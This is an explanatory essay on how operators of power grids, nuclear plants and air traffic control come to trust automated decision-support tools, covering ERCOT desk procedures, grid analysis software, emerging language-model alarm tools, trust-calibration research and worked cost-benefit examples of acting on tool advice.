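# How operators in safety-critical infrastructure come to trust automated decision-support systems

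## Control rooms, their operators and the tools they use

Control room operators run power grids and nuclear plants and direct air traffic around the clock, and they see most of what they control through screens. Software has assisted them for decades, at first by displaying measurements and later by detecting faults, forecasting and suggesting what to do. A decision-support system is software that detects, diagnoses, predicts or recommends for a person who has the authority to act. That person can follow the advice, check it first or ignore it. Following bad advice can black out a region, and ignoring a good tool sometimes leads to an accident it would have prevented. Researchers have long studied how operators come to trust automated tools and whether that trust is justified. Grid companies now face the same questions with machine learning and language models.

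The electricity transmission grid, the high-voltage network between power plants and local distribution companies, is a good example of control-room work. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) counts 18 reliability coordinators in North America, each of which oversees a whole region, and 180 transmission operators, which run the lines and substations. All of them must follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

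### A shift at the transmission desk

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) fills both roles for a grid that carries about 90 percent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Shift Supervisor Desk Operating Procedure* (2021) lists six desks, including one for committing generators in advance and one for the direct-current links to neighbouring grids. A shift supervisor supports the operators and coordinates the desks.

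The operator at the Transmission and Security desk is responsible for the transmission lines. ERCOT's *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2026) sets the aim of preventing even the most severe single failure from causing instability, an uncontrolled break-up of the grid or cascading outages. During a shift, the operator reviews alarms, the results of the analysis programs, planned and unplanned outages, the demand forecast and the limits on voltage and stability. The operator also runs a study of the next day's peak hour to look for failures that the grid could not absorb, and checks that the South Texas nuclear plant has at least two lines in service from independent groups. The operator gives most orders by voice. The recipient repeats the order back, and the operator confirms that the repeat was correct.

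ERCOT's operators may cut off customers, known as load shedding, without approval from anyone above them, and they must act without delay. They try cheaper measures first. Anderson and colleagues list free actions first, such as switching a capacitor or a line, then costly ones, such as ordering generators to raise or lower their output, and load shedding last. The numbered steps in the procedure are only an index, and the operator decides which to take, in what order, and what to add.

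An operations support engineer repairs the network model when a program fails and runs studies by hand. Field crews drive to substations to do work that cannot be done remotely, such as turning a crank. They also report what they find there. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a study of Nordic control rooms, cites earlier research that describes these crews as the operators' eyes and ears. The Nordic transmission companies divide control-room work differently from ERCOT. Balancing engineers maintain the grid's frequency, switching engineers reroute power, analysts calculate how much power the lines may carry, and an engineer on duty oversees all of this work.

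Operators and engineers have different backgrounds, which affects how they judge new tools. American operators mostly come from line crews, substations or the reactors of navy ships, while power system engineers often have advanced degrees and training in mathematical modelling. Operators know each transformer by its sound, vibration and temperature, even when an engineer's model treats two with the same rating as identical. Anderson and colleagues describe engineers as fond of novelty and operators as sceptical of it, demanding extreme consistency, availability, reliability and accuracy from any new tool. Many individuals will not fit these descriptions, but a tool that impresses engineers may not satisfy the operators who must act on its output.

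Experienced operators decide largely by recognition. The psychologist Gary Klein developed this model by studying firefighters. An expert matches the situation to earlier ones, picks the first plausible course of action, simulates it mentally, and considers another only if the first fails in that simulation. Grid operators do the same, but they also run a computer simulation to support the mental one.

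### From measurement to simulation

Control-room software computes its picture of the grid using voltages, power flows and switch positions. Sensors send these readings every few seconds through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries commands back to the equipment. When a breaker changes position or a value crosses a limit, the software raises an alarm. ERCOT sorts its alarms into eight tabs, including ones for the status of 345-kilovolt equipment, line overloads and "all other alarms".

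Operators check an alarm before acting on it. If the software reports a line out of service and nobody has filed an outage, the operator must first establish that the telemetry is accurate and that the line is not out for a short approved job. If the alarm is valid and urgent, the operator studies its effects and takes measures if a further failure would load any equipment beyond 98 percent of its emergency rating. This is manageable for one alarm, but Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a 2025 presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, cites floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. An operator in Svensson's study complained that many events carry the same priority, which makes it hard for staff to know which ones need a reaction.

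Raw telemetry does not give the condition of the grid, because meters drift, links drop out and some points have no meter. The state estimator is a program that reconciles the readings with a model of the network. Its unknowns, written together as x, are the voltage and phase angle at every node. For any candidate x, the laws of circuits give the value h_i(x) that meter number i ought to show. The program searches for the x that minimises

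J(x) = Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

where z_i is the actual reading and σ_i is the typical error of that meter, so that a precise meter counts for more than a rough one. Since there are normally more readings than unknowns, a reading that disagrees badly with the rest stands out, and the software can flag it or drop it.

The search sometimes fails to settle on an answer. If bad telemetry is the cause, the company responsible for the data has ten minutes to deal with it. After that, the company and ERCOT agree on the "best assumed" value by telephone and someone enters it by hand, so even the most basic computed picture of the grid sometimes includes values that people agreed on.

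Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's result. A contingency is the loss of a piece of equipment. The program removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, solves for the new power flows, then restores the equipment and repeats the process with the next piece. A single run for the western North American grid can cover more than 9,000 failures. Standards that followed the 2003 Northeast blackout require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, but most companies do one every five minutes.

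Anderson and colleagues give an example on a synthetic network. One of three lines between Seattle and Renton is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70 percent of their limit. An operator can work out without a computer that if one of these two fails, the last line will carry about 140 percent of its limit, trip and perhaps start a cascade. The simulation gives an overload of 34.8 percent rather than 40, presumably because a little of the power flows along other routes. The operator's arithmetic is a fair check on the program here, but such a check is much weaker in unusual conditions, when the computed answer matters most. Experienced operators can usually tell which way a control action will push the grid, but they find it very hard to estimate by how much.

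The program also has known gaps. It computes the state the grid would settle into after a failure and assumes that the grid survives the transition. It does not account for other equipment that would trip as a result, and it compares results only with preset limits. Some simulated failures produce no solution, which can mean that the failure would cause a voltage collapse or that the model contains a mistake. In most such cases, the operator immediately calls an engineer to find out which.

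Each of these programs depends on the one before it. Every ten minutes, ERCOT runs stability programs that use inputs from the state estimator and contingency analysis to calculate how much power can safely cross certain parts of the grid. When the estimator stops solving, the operator and the engineer have 15 minutes to get it working again. If they fail, the engineer must complete a manual assessment within 30 minutes of the last good solution and another every 30 minutes after that. Meanwhile, the operator warns the nuclear plants and issues an advisory to the transmission companies.

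Such failures are a normal part of the job. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* cites 521 failures involving the energy management system, the package that combines SCADA with the analysis programs. Companies reported them voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, at a rate of about eight a month. *Situational Awareness*, from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, puts the run-time of these systems at 99.99 percent, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF) reported a limited industry survey on what a control room needs most if the whole package is lost. Voice links to the outside ranked first, state estimation and contingency analysis eighth, and forecasting eleventh and last. Any AI tool that relies on these programs therefore depends on software that operators already know how to work without.

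### Why control rooms change slowly

The most obvious reason is the size of the possible harm. If an overloaded line trips, its power moves to other lines, which may trip too, and operators have only 15 minutes to act when the most dangerous limits are breached. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze generators and pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, by Kroposki's figures, above the 67 gigawatts previously considered an extreme winter peak. ERCOT ordered power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

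Events like this are also rare, so a new tool gets few chances to prove itself in the conditions where people most want help. Rarity is a further difficulty for machine learning, which needs examples to learn from. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), another presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists among the hurdles extreme cases the software has not been trained on and operating data that developers cannot get because of confidentiality agreements.

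NERC certifies the people who run the North American transmission grid, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually. An operator who follows bad advice therefore puts their own certification or license at risk, as well as the grid. Choi asks whether an AI could meet the certification standard. Security rules also restrict the software, so a control room cannot simply subscribe to the latest commercial model over the internet. Kroposki states that NERC's rules currently allow no cloud services, while ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says more cautiously that existing definitions may need revision before critical systems can move to the cloud.

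Transformers, lines and reactors stay in service for decades, so new software has to work with existing equipment. One nuclear operator whom Svensson interviewed expected future plants to have screens but keep a separate hardwired system, because a fully digital control room would be too exposed to cyberattack.

Answers from the 15 Nordic operators who filled in Svensson's questionnaire suggest that the remaining reluctance to accept automation comes more from experience than from temperament, although one respondent did speak of "a very conservative industry". Sixty percent were dissatisfied with their present support tools. They described old systems, new ones that arrived without a proper introduction, and software that was not fully tested when it went live. All 15 expected more automation, and 80 percent thought it would make their tasks more efficient. The sample is small and made up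 of volunteers, but their complaint is specific, and one of them said that more reliable tools would increase acceptance of automation.

### AI tools in 2025 and 2026

AI has many possible uses in power-system control rooms. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, describes a tremendous amount of research and new products, and a power system that is growing more complex. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in 2022, partly out of concern about data overload and the mental load on operators. ERCOT's white paper lists dozens of applications, most of which ERCOT does not use in its control rooms.

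Forecasting is a clear example of machine learning already in use on the grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* traces it back to neural networks for short-term demand, one of the earliest grid applications of machine learning. ERCOT now has two newer forecasting tools, one for the charge left in the state's batteries and one for large flexible loads, meaning big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and the main forecast averages the results of several models. Forecasting has an advantage over most other uses because anyone can check its accuracy against the true value within hours or days.

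Several tools are on trial or in development. ERCOT is building a detector for errors in market prices to replace a rule-based method that could miss some problems for more than six months. Its white paper lists the detector among deployed systems but also describes it as still in development, with early results, so it is safer to assume it has not been deployed. The Dutch grid company TenneT has tried GridOptions, a tool that suggests switching actions to relieve congestion, which occurs when the power on a line exceeds what it can safely carry.

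Language models have entered control-room software mainly as tools for handling alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, presents its program aLLarMa in *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). An operator types a plain-English request, such as one for all voltage alarms, and gets a table, a diagram and a written explanation. The program keeps operational data separate from the language model and can run on a local server or a laptop with no internet connection. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions. Anyone can try the public demonstration, but EPRI reports no use in a working control room.

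The National Laboratory of the Rockies has a more ambitious project, eGridGPT, which combines language models with a digital twin, a running simulation of the grid, so that its recommendations can draw on simulated results as well as text. In a mock-up that Kroposki presents, the software works through a flood of alarms, finds substations that have stopped reporting, and offers to reset the link, rerun the power flow and adjust generation. The operator answers yes or no to each offer. By June 2026, Choi could show a federally funded alarm dashboard running on the laboratory's own premises, but named no utility that had deployed it.

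The remaining uses are proposals. ERCOT suggests using machine learning to speed up the calculations behind congestion management, which are now slow enough to limit what staff can study in real time. It also suggests language models that would recommend actions in an emergency, including load shedding. The white paper lists this second idea under potential uses, although it describes it in the present tense, as something that language models do. ERCOT also names internal obstacles, including scattered and incomplete data and a shortage of staff trained to build such models.

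An EPRI director told the trade publication Utility Dive that utility executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects. Executives do not work at the transmission desk, however, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, from the company that runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, warns that AI's potential will take time to realise. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis, for example, since the 1970s, but the layout of the grid changes constantly, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data. Anderson and colleagues judged that few if any of these tools had reached a utility's control room by 2024.

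## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

When people say that an operator trusts a tool, they may mean that the operator thinks well of it, that the operator uses it, or that the tool is good. Researchers call the first trust, the second reliance and the third trustworthiness, because any one of them can be true without the others.

Trust is an attitude. An operator trusts a tool to the extent that they expect it to help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and matters. This definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which much later research builds on. Reliance is behaviour, either acting on the tool's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and describes how well it actually performs the task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a demand forecast can be trustworthy in an ordinary April week and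 useless in a freeze like the one in Texas in February 2021.

How often operators use a tool can be a misleading measure of how much they trust it. A transmission operator may have little trust in a contingency analysis program because they believe its model of one substation is bad, but still rely on it heavily, running it to meet the reliability standards and acting on most of its results. A colleague may think highly of a program that plans how to restore power after a blackout, but never rely on it because no blackout happens during their career. Ranking the two programs by use would put the less trusted one first.

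Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that arises from beliefs about a tool. This attitude helps to produce an intention to rely on the tool, which the operator acts on if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a tool may still not use it, because there is no time to start it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In simulated process plants, operators who were sure of themselves and doubted the automatic controller tended to work by hand, while those who doubted themselves tended to leave the job to the machine. Self-confidence can be misplaced, as in one experiment that Lee and See describe, where people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

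### What trust rests on

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson point out in *Understanding Is Key* that the usual definitions of trust in machines began as definitions of trust between people. They fit machines imperfectly, since a machine has no intentions and does not know that anyone trusts it. One difference appeared in an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. When they believed they were dealing with a machine, their trust was more closely related to their decision to hand over control. The experimenters suggested that this was because people share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible for what a machine does. If so, the feeling should be even stronger for operators who could lose their licence.

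Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a tool into performance, process and purpose. For a program that recommends switching actions on the grid, performance is its record of good and bad recommendations and how predictable it is. Process is how the program works, and an operator who trusts it on this ground understands its method and thinks it suits the situation. Purpose is why the developers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A program designed for the loss of a single line may have an excellent record and still be unsuitable when a storm has taken out five lines.

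Operators use one ground for trust to infer another, guessing a tool's method from its record or predicting its record from its method. Trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds, but can collapse if its only ground fails. Researchers once expected trust in automation to grow as it does in a marriage, starting with observed performance and ending in something like faith. In later experiments, however, participants who read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith in that purpose and only afterwards judged how dependable and predictable the automation was. Operators start from the same position with a new control-room tool, because it has a stated purpose but no local record.

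Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well an operator's trust fits a tool. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the tool can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. It is poor if, for example, an operator trusts a tool that is right 70 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the tool, or to a particular time and situation.

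A single accuracy figure makes specificity easy to overlook. A tool might give correct advice 99 percent of the time in ordinary weather and 80 percent of the time in storms, which take up a tenth of the year. Its average accuracy would be about 97 percent. An operator who always expects 97 percent is perfectly calibrated over the year, but trusts the tool slightly too little in ordinary weather and far too much in storms.

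Calibration is also difficult to measure in practice because trust and capability have no common unit. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a chart, with trust on one axis and capability on the other, but a trust score of four out of five on a questionnaire does not correspond to any error rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking operators how often they expect the tool to be right and then counting how often it is.

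### Misuse, disuse and rational caution

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms the field uses to describe inappropriate reliance on automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the automation.

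Lee and See give examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Most reliance is less clear-cut, because operators can follow a tool only for some tasks or only after checking its output.

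To call something disuse is to imply that the operator should have used the tool. Whether that is true depends on the stakes as well as on the tool's accuracy. Let p be the chance that a particular piece of advice is right. Following correct advice gains B, and following wrong advice costs L, both measured against what the operator would have done without the tool. The expected gain from following the advice is

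pB − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when

p > L / (L + B)

If B is 1 and L is 50, following the advice is worthwhile only if it has a better than 50 in 51 chance of being right, or about 98 percent. With a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who followed 100 pieces of advice would gain 95 and lose 250. An operator can therefore believe the 95 percent figure and still be right to ignore the advice, so ignoring it is not necessarily a sign of distrust.

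The threshold moves a great deal with the action at stake. The values below are only illustrations.

| What the tool advises | B | L | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a capacitor, which the operator can switch back | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Change the output of several generators | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Cut off customers on a calm day | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Cut off customers when a cascade is likely | 50 | 50 | 50% |
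| Look at a possible conflict between two aircraft | 50 | 1 | 2% |

The two rows on cutting off customers differ because B includes the harm that correct advice prevents. Caution that makes sense when conditions are calm can therefore be a serious mistake an hour later, when doing nothing has also become dangerous.

Operators can also check the advice before acting on it. If a check takes effort worth c and finds every error, its expected value is pB − c. For the 95 percent tool and a c of 0.2, checking yields 0.75 per piece of advice, while following blindly loses 1.55 and ignoring the tool yields nothing. A tool can therefore be worth consulting even when it is too unreliable to follow without checking. This no longer holds if checking takes more effort than solving the problem by hand, and real checks are less valuable than this estimate because they miss some errors.

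Caution becomes disuse when an operator ignores a tool despite having good reason to know that it meets the threshold in the current conditions. In the first months of using a new tool, a cautious operator usually lacks the evidence to know this. Even if the tool's advice is always correct, an operator needs to see about 150 cases in a row to be 95 percent confident that it is right more than 98 percent of the time, and this assumes that those cases resemble the current one.

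Disuse can then sustain itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and have no reason to change their minds. The loop is harder to break when automation carries out actions, because operators can see how well it controls a pump, for example, only by letting it do so. If a tool only gives advice, they can compare that advice with events even while ignoring it.

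The benefit of following good advice (B) and the loss from following bad advice (L) also depend on who bears them. An operator may lose a certificate for following bad advice but may never have to explain rejecting good advice, so L is large and B is small for the operator, even if the company and its customers would gain from more reliance. Refusing the advice is then rational for the operator, although the public would see it as disuse, and improving the system's accuracy may not be enough to change it.

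### How air traffic controllers learn a tool's weak spots

Air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom already work with imperfect decision support, including software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers deal with it. The research is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft. Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers at work in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

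Controllers described their tools in terms of where the tools went wrong. One recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed "were never conflicts", and said that the skill lay in weeding out the spurious ones. Another judged 90 percent of a tool's output to be "spot on" but was wary of the rest, saying, "I've been caught out here before." Both attitudes make sense under the rule above. Looking at a false conflict takes a few seconds, so a controller can tolerate many of them, but must be much more confident that the tool is right before giving an aircraft an instruction.

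British controllers learn some of this from colleagues in their watch, a group that shares a shift pattern and includes assistants and engineers as well as controllers. Members see which shortcuts their colleagues take or avoid, ask why, and pass on tips. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment.

Procter and Rouncefield describe the result as "trust contours". A controller's trust in a tool varies across situations at work, much as height varies across a contour map. Controllers accept the output in some situations, always double-check it in others, and trust it to varying degrees in between. The contours shift as controllers gain experience and hear about other people's. This is close to what Lee and See call specificity, but Procter and Rouncefield also describe how people acquire it on the job and how much of it comes from the group.

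Knowing when a tool is likely to be wrong can make its advice worth following the rest of the time. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 100 are wrong. Its 90 percent accuracy is well below the 98 percent needed when L is 50 and B is 1. But if 95 of the errors occur in 150 situations that the controller has learnt to recognise, only 5 of the other 850 pieces of advice are wrong. In those 850 cases the tool is right 99.4 percent of the time and worth following, even with no change to the software.

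Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools do not have to be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise their limits. This seems right as far as it goes, but they did not compare controllers' opinions with a record of the tools' errors, so it is unknown how accurately controllers judge those limits. If two watches disagree about where the same tool is weak, at least one of them is mistaken. The conclusion also depends on a tool's weaknesses staying the same long enough for people to learn them. A new version of a machine-learning model may fail in different situations from the old one, and the watch's shared knowledge would then be out of date without anyone noticing. Procter and Rouncefield call for training in the tools' strengths and weaknesses, and for explanations that let controllers connect a tool's behaviour with the circumstances.

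### Trust before first use

Operators have expectations of a tool before they have seen it in operation. Lee and See attribute this initial trust to experience in similar situations, reputation and gossip. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but the effect disappeared when participants heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were. Pilots, who were used to automation, also trusted and relied on it more than students did, and factory operators who had already worked with computers were more willing to accept new computerised systems.

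The evidence from the energy industry is thinner. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) analyse a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators, apparently the same 15 who complained about old and untested software in Svensson's earlier study. Besides reliability, these operators worried about stress and the skills they would need. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder attribute the operators' hesitation to an overload of tools as well as to past experiences. If they are right, operators will somewhat distrust even an excellent new product because of their experience with earlier ones.

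In *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher*, Sami, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) from Tampere University in Finland describe six weeks they spent with a mid-sized European energy company that wanted to start using AI. They held 16 group interviews across nine parts of the business, but only 15 employees took part, some of them twice. Staff across the company wanted AI to make suggestions and people to decide. One said, "AI could do checking for us and we then approved."

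That preference is consistent with operators wanting to keep their authority, but it is weak evidence about control rooms. Sami and colleagues list the participants as engineers, customer-service and finance staff, managers and support staff, and describe none of them as control-room operators. The company's two demonstrations dealt with customer emails and document searches. The researchers also did not measure trust. Employees may want to approve every result because they doubt the software, but someone who must sign the accounts would want to do so even if the software made no errors.

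A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), goes further and concludes that operators' trust calibration towards AI forms before deployment. The thesis is based on interviews with two energy practitioners, in Denmark and Germany, and one AI security researcher, and it describes its findings as exploratory. The conclusion is also worded too strongly, because calibration means that trust matches the tool's real performance, which nobody in the control room can know before deployment. People can form expectations in advance, which experience may later confirm or correct.

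Samples this small can show that something happens and reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, but they provide almost no information about how common it is. Even if the researchers had drawn the 15 Nordic operators at random, the 60 percent who were dissatisfied with their tools would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 32 to 84 percent. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues in ways that this range does not account for. None of the three energy studies compared operators who had used bad tools with operators who had not, so it is plausible but untested that past disappointments make operators hesitant now.

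### Questionnaires, logs and heartbeats

The simplest way to find out whether operators trust a tool is to ask them. Questionnaires address the attitude itself, and they work even for tools that people have not yet used. But people's answers do not always match their behavior. Lee and See cite research in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then used the automated aids less.

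Researchers can instead record how often operators follow the advice, how long they take, and how much they check first. These data come from the work itself, but they measure reliance, which can have causes other than trust. An operator may follow a tool's advice because the rules require it, or because there is no time to think. Operators may also appear to follow advice when they have reached the same answer on their own.

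A pilot study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used both approaches and added a third. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions when contingency analysis predicts a violation. A single participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid in a replica control room, both with and without ACAT. After each trial, the participant rated either ACAT or the ordinary operating procedures on a five-point scale for items such as reliability, understandability and faith. The software logged every action, and a chest harness recorded the participant's heartbeat, which tends to vary less as mental workload rises.

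In five of the seven scenarios, the participant trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every component. The average ratings were between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues also used the logs to score how much the participant had to change the grid to solve each problem, where lower is better. In one scenario, the score while planning was 528 with ACAT and 758 without. Practice cannot explain the difference, because the participant did the version with ACAT first. Wenskovitch and colleagues interpret such cases as signs that the tool helped an operator who did not trust it. But the score was worse with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, so the participant's low trust in the tool as a whole may have been justified.

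The participant also complained that ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name. Other complaints were that it recommended cutting off customers too often and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off customers. Interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it, so the participant often avoided using it. Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse, but by the reasoning about checks above, it looks more like a sensible response to advice that took more effort to check than it was worth.

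The study is most useful for the disagreements between its measures. The participant gave their own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario, including one in which the final solution left equipment outside its limits. In that trial, the participant had found a complete solution in the study simulation but left out a step when applying it to the simulated grid, confident that it was unnecessary. In another scenario, the heart data indicated a higher workload without ACAT, while the questionnaire indicated a higher workload with it. With only one participant, tested on three days, the study cannot establish whether such conflicts are typical. However, a researcher who had used only one of these measures could have reached a different conclusion.

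### Is trust an explanation?

Some critics think better instruments will not solve the problem, because words like trust explain nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) accuse their field of treating everyday labels for states of mind as science. Their worked example is complacency, which roughly means checking automation too little, but the criticism extends to trust. They argue that these folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argue that the models cannot be falsified and are easily stretched to situations they were never about. They would put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on what operators observably do.

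Explaining an operator's behavior by a lack of trust can be circular. Suppose an operator ignores a correct warning and an investigator concludes that the operator did not trust the system, with the ignored warning as the only evidence. This kind of explanation fits any outcome and gives engineers nothing to repair. They could act on a more specific explanation, such as that the tool shows bus numbers while the operator thinks in substation names.

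Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness. They also insisted that these concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can disprove claims about them. Researchers can measure each one with behavioural, physiological and subjective methods and can model it on a computer.

The experiments in Lee and See's review give this reply some support. When one automatic controller developed a fault, operators' trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall. It could easily have fallen, so this was a real test of the idea that trust attaches to particular functions. In another study, a mathematical model that tracked changes over time accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how operators relied on automation in a simulated plant. But the review also contains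 some support for the critics. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 19 percent, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

On balance, the reply succeeds for experiments in which researchers measure trust separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is much less successful for the way people usually talk about trust in control rooms. If a utility's logs show that operators rejected 40 percent of a tool's recommendations, the operators may have distrusted the tool. It is also possible that the advice was bad or arrived too late, or that the consequences of a mistake were too serious to rely on a tool with that level of accuracy. The logs alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

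## What a caught error proves

Operators can judge a tool partly by the problems it catches. A catch is a case in which a tool flags or stops a real problem before it does harm. Power companies and software vendors publish catches as success stories, and some add up the money they believe they saved. But a catch justifies relying on the tool only if five premises hold:

1. The problem was real.
2. It would have done harm if nobody had acted.
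3. Nobody else would have noticed it in time.
4. Future problems will resemble this one.
5. Someone counted the tool's misses, the real problems it gave no warning about, as carefully as its catches.

### A hot bearing at a power plant

Luminant's *Air Preheater Hot End Bearing Temperature High* describes a typical catch. Staff at the Power Optimization Center of Luminant, a Texas power company, monitor its plants remotely. They warned one plant that a bearing was heating up in its air preheater, which uses exhaust gas to warm the air for the boiler. Plant staff found low lubricating oil pressure and traced it to a partly blocked filter. They changed the filters, and the temperature returned to normal.

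The oil pressure, the state of the filter and the effect of the repair all show that this problem was real. Many warnings are harder to confirm. If staff open a machine and find nothing wrong, the warning may have been false, or it may have come before the damage was visible.

It is less certain that the fault would have done harm. Luminant argues that the temperature was rising rapidly and that staff would eventually have had to shut down the air preheater, which would have shut down the whole generating unit. This is plausible, but the temperature might also have levelled off, and the repair made it impossible to find out.

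Luminant accepts that the plant's ordinary alarms would have sounded, so the tool just gave staff more time. That extra time made a difference only if the bearing was heating up quickly. Suppose the alarm sounds 20 degrees below the point at which staff must shut the machine down. If the bearing warms by two degrees an hour, they have ten hours after the alarm to change a filter, but at two degrees a minute they have only ten minutes.

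Other catches support this premise better. Luminant's *Generator Exciter Bearing High Vibration* describes maintenance work on a booster fan that worsened its vibration and cut off the plant's vibration reading, leaving the operators unaware of the problem. Staff at the monitoring centre could still follow it through other instruments. An account in Power Magazine describes a step change in a turbine bearing's vibration that was traced to a faulty temperature controller. The change was too small to set off any of the plant's normal alarms.

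The bearing catch is evidence about slow faults in machines with sensors. It is weak evidence about sudden failures, or about conditions the software has not learnt to treat as normal. EPRI Journal (2018) reports that the cold of a polar vortex once set off "a storm of unexpected alarms" at a monitoring centre, and staff had to retrain the software to accept such temperatures.

A success story also cannot show how often the tool failed. EPRI Journal quotes a member of one fleet's monitoring staff who counted more than 400 catches in 2017. The software caught about 95 percent of the problems if the fleet also had 20 failures without a warning, but only about half if it had 400.

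Even if all five premises hold, the catch was the work of several people as well as the software. At Luminant, someone at the centre judged that the warning was worth passing on, and plant staff worked out the cause. The catch is therefore a reason to investigate the tool's warnings, but not to let it shut down machines by itself.

### What an avoided failure is worth

Monitoring centres exist partly because plants do not have enough specialists to study all their own data. The American power company Entergy reconsidered the idea in 2001, according to Power Magazine, so that its most experienced staff could serve 18 plants. At Duke Energy's centre, as EPRI describes it, pattern-recognition software detects small changes in a plant's readings, and the centre then notifies specialists and the people responsible for the equipment. When a warning proves right, a centre can log a catch and estimate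 its value as

V = pC − r

where C is the cost of the failure, p is the chance that it would have happened without the warning, and r is the cost of the repair.

In a worked example from Power Magazine, a plant found a damaged coupling on a pump. If the pump had failed while running and its standby had then failed to start, the plant would have lost 34 percent of its power for 12 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The staff estimated the probability of this at 0.10, so they valued the catch at $10,000, excluding repair costs. They did not put a price on the injuries or deaths that flying pieces of the coupling could have caused.

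The value of the catch is proportional to the assumed probability:

| Assumed chance of the failure | Value of the catch |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 |
| 10% (the plant's estimate) | $10,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 |

Part of this probability is easy to check, because plants test their standby pumps and keep records. Even if the running pump was certain to fail, the whole scenario could not be more likely than the standby pump failing to start. If the standby failed to start in one test out of 100, the catch was worth at most $1,000.

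Staff can often decide whether to act on a warning without knowing the probability of serious damage. Power Magazine's *Coal plant O&M continuous on-line monitoring cuts downtime costs* describes a plant that replaced a bearing for less than $7,000 and avoided damage that could have cost more than $200,000. At those prices, the repair was worthwhile if the chance of serious damage was above 3.5 percent. But the expected saving, after subtracting the cost of the repair, is about $3,000 if the chance was 5 percent and $173,000 if it was 90 percent. An engineer can therefore be right to act on a warning even when the saving recorded in the log is much too high.

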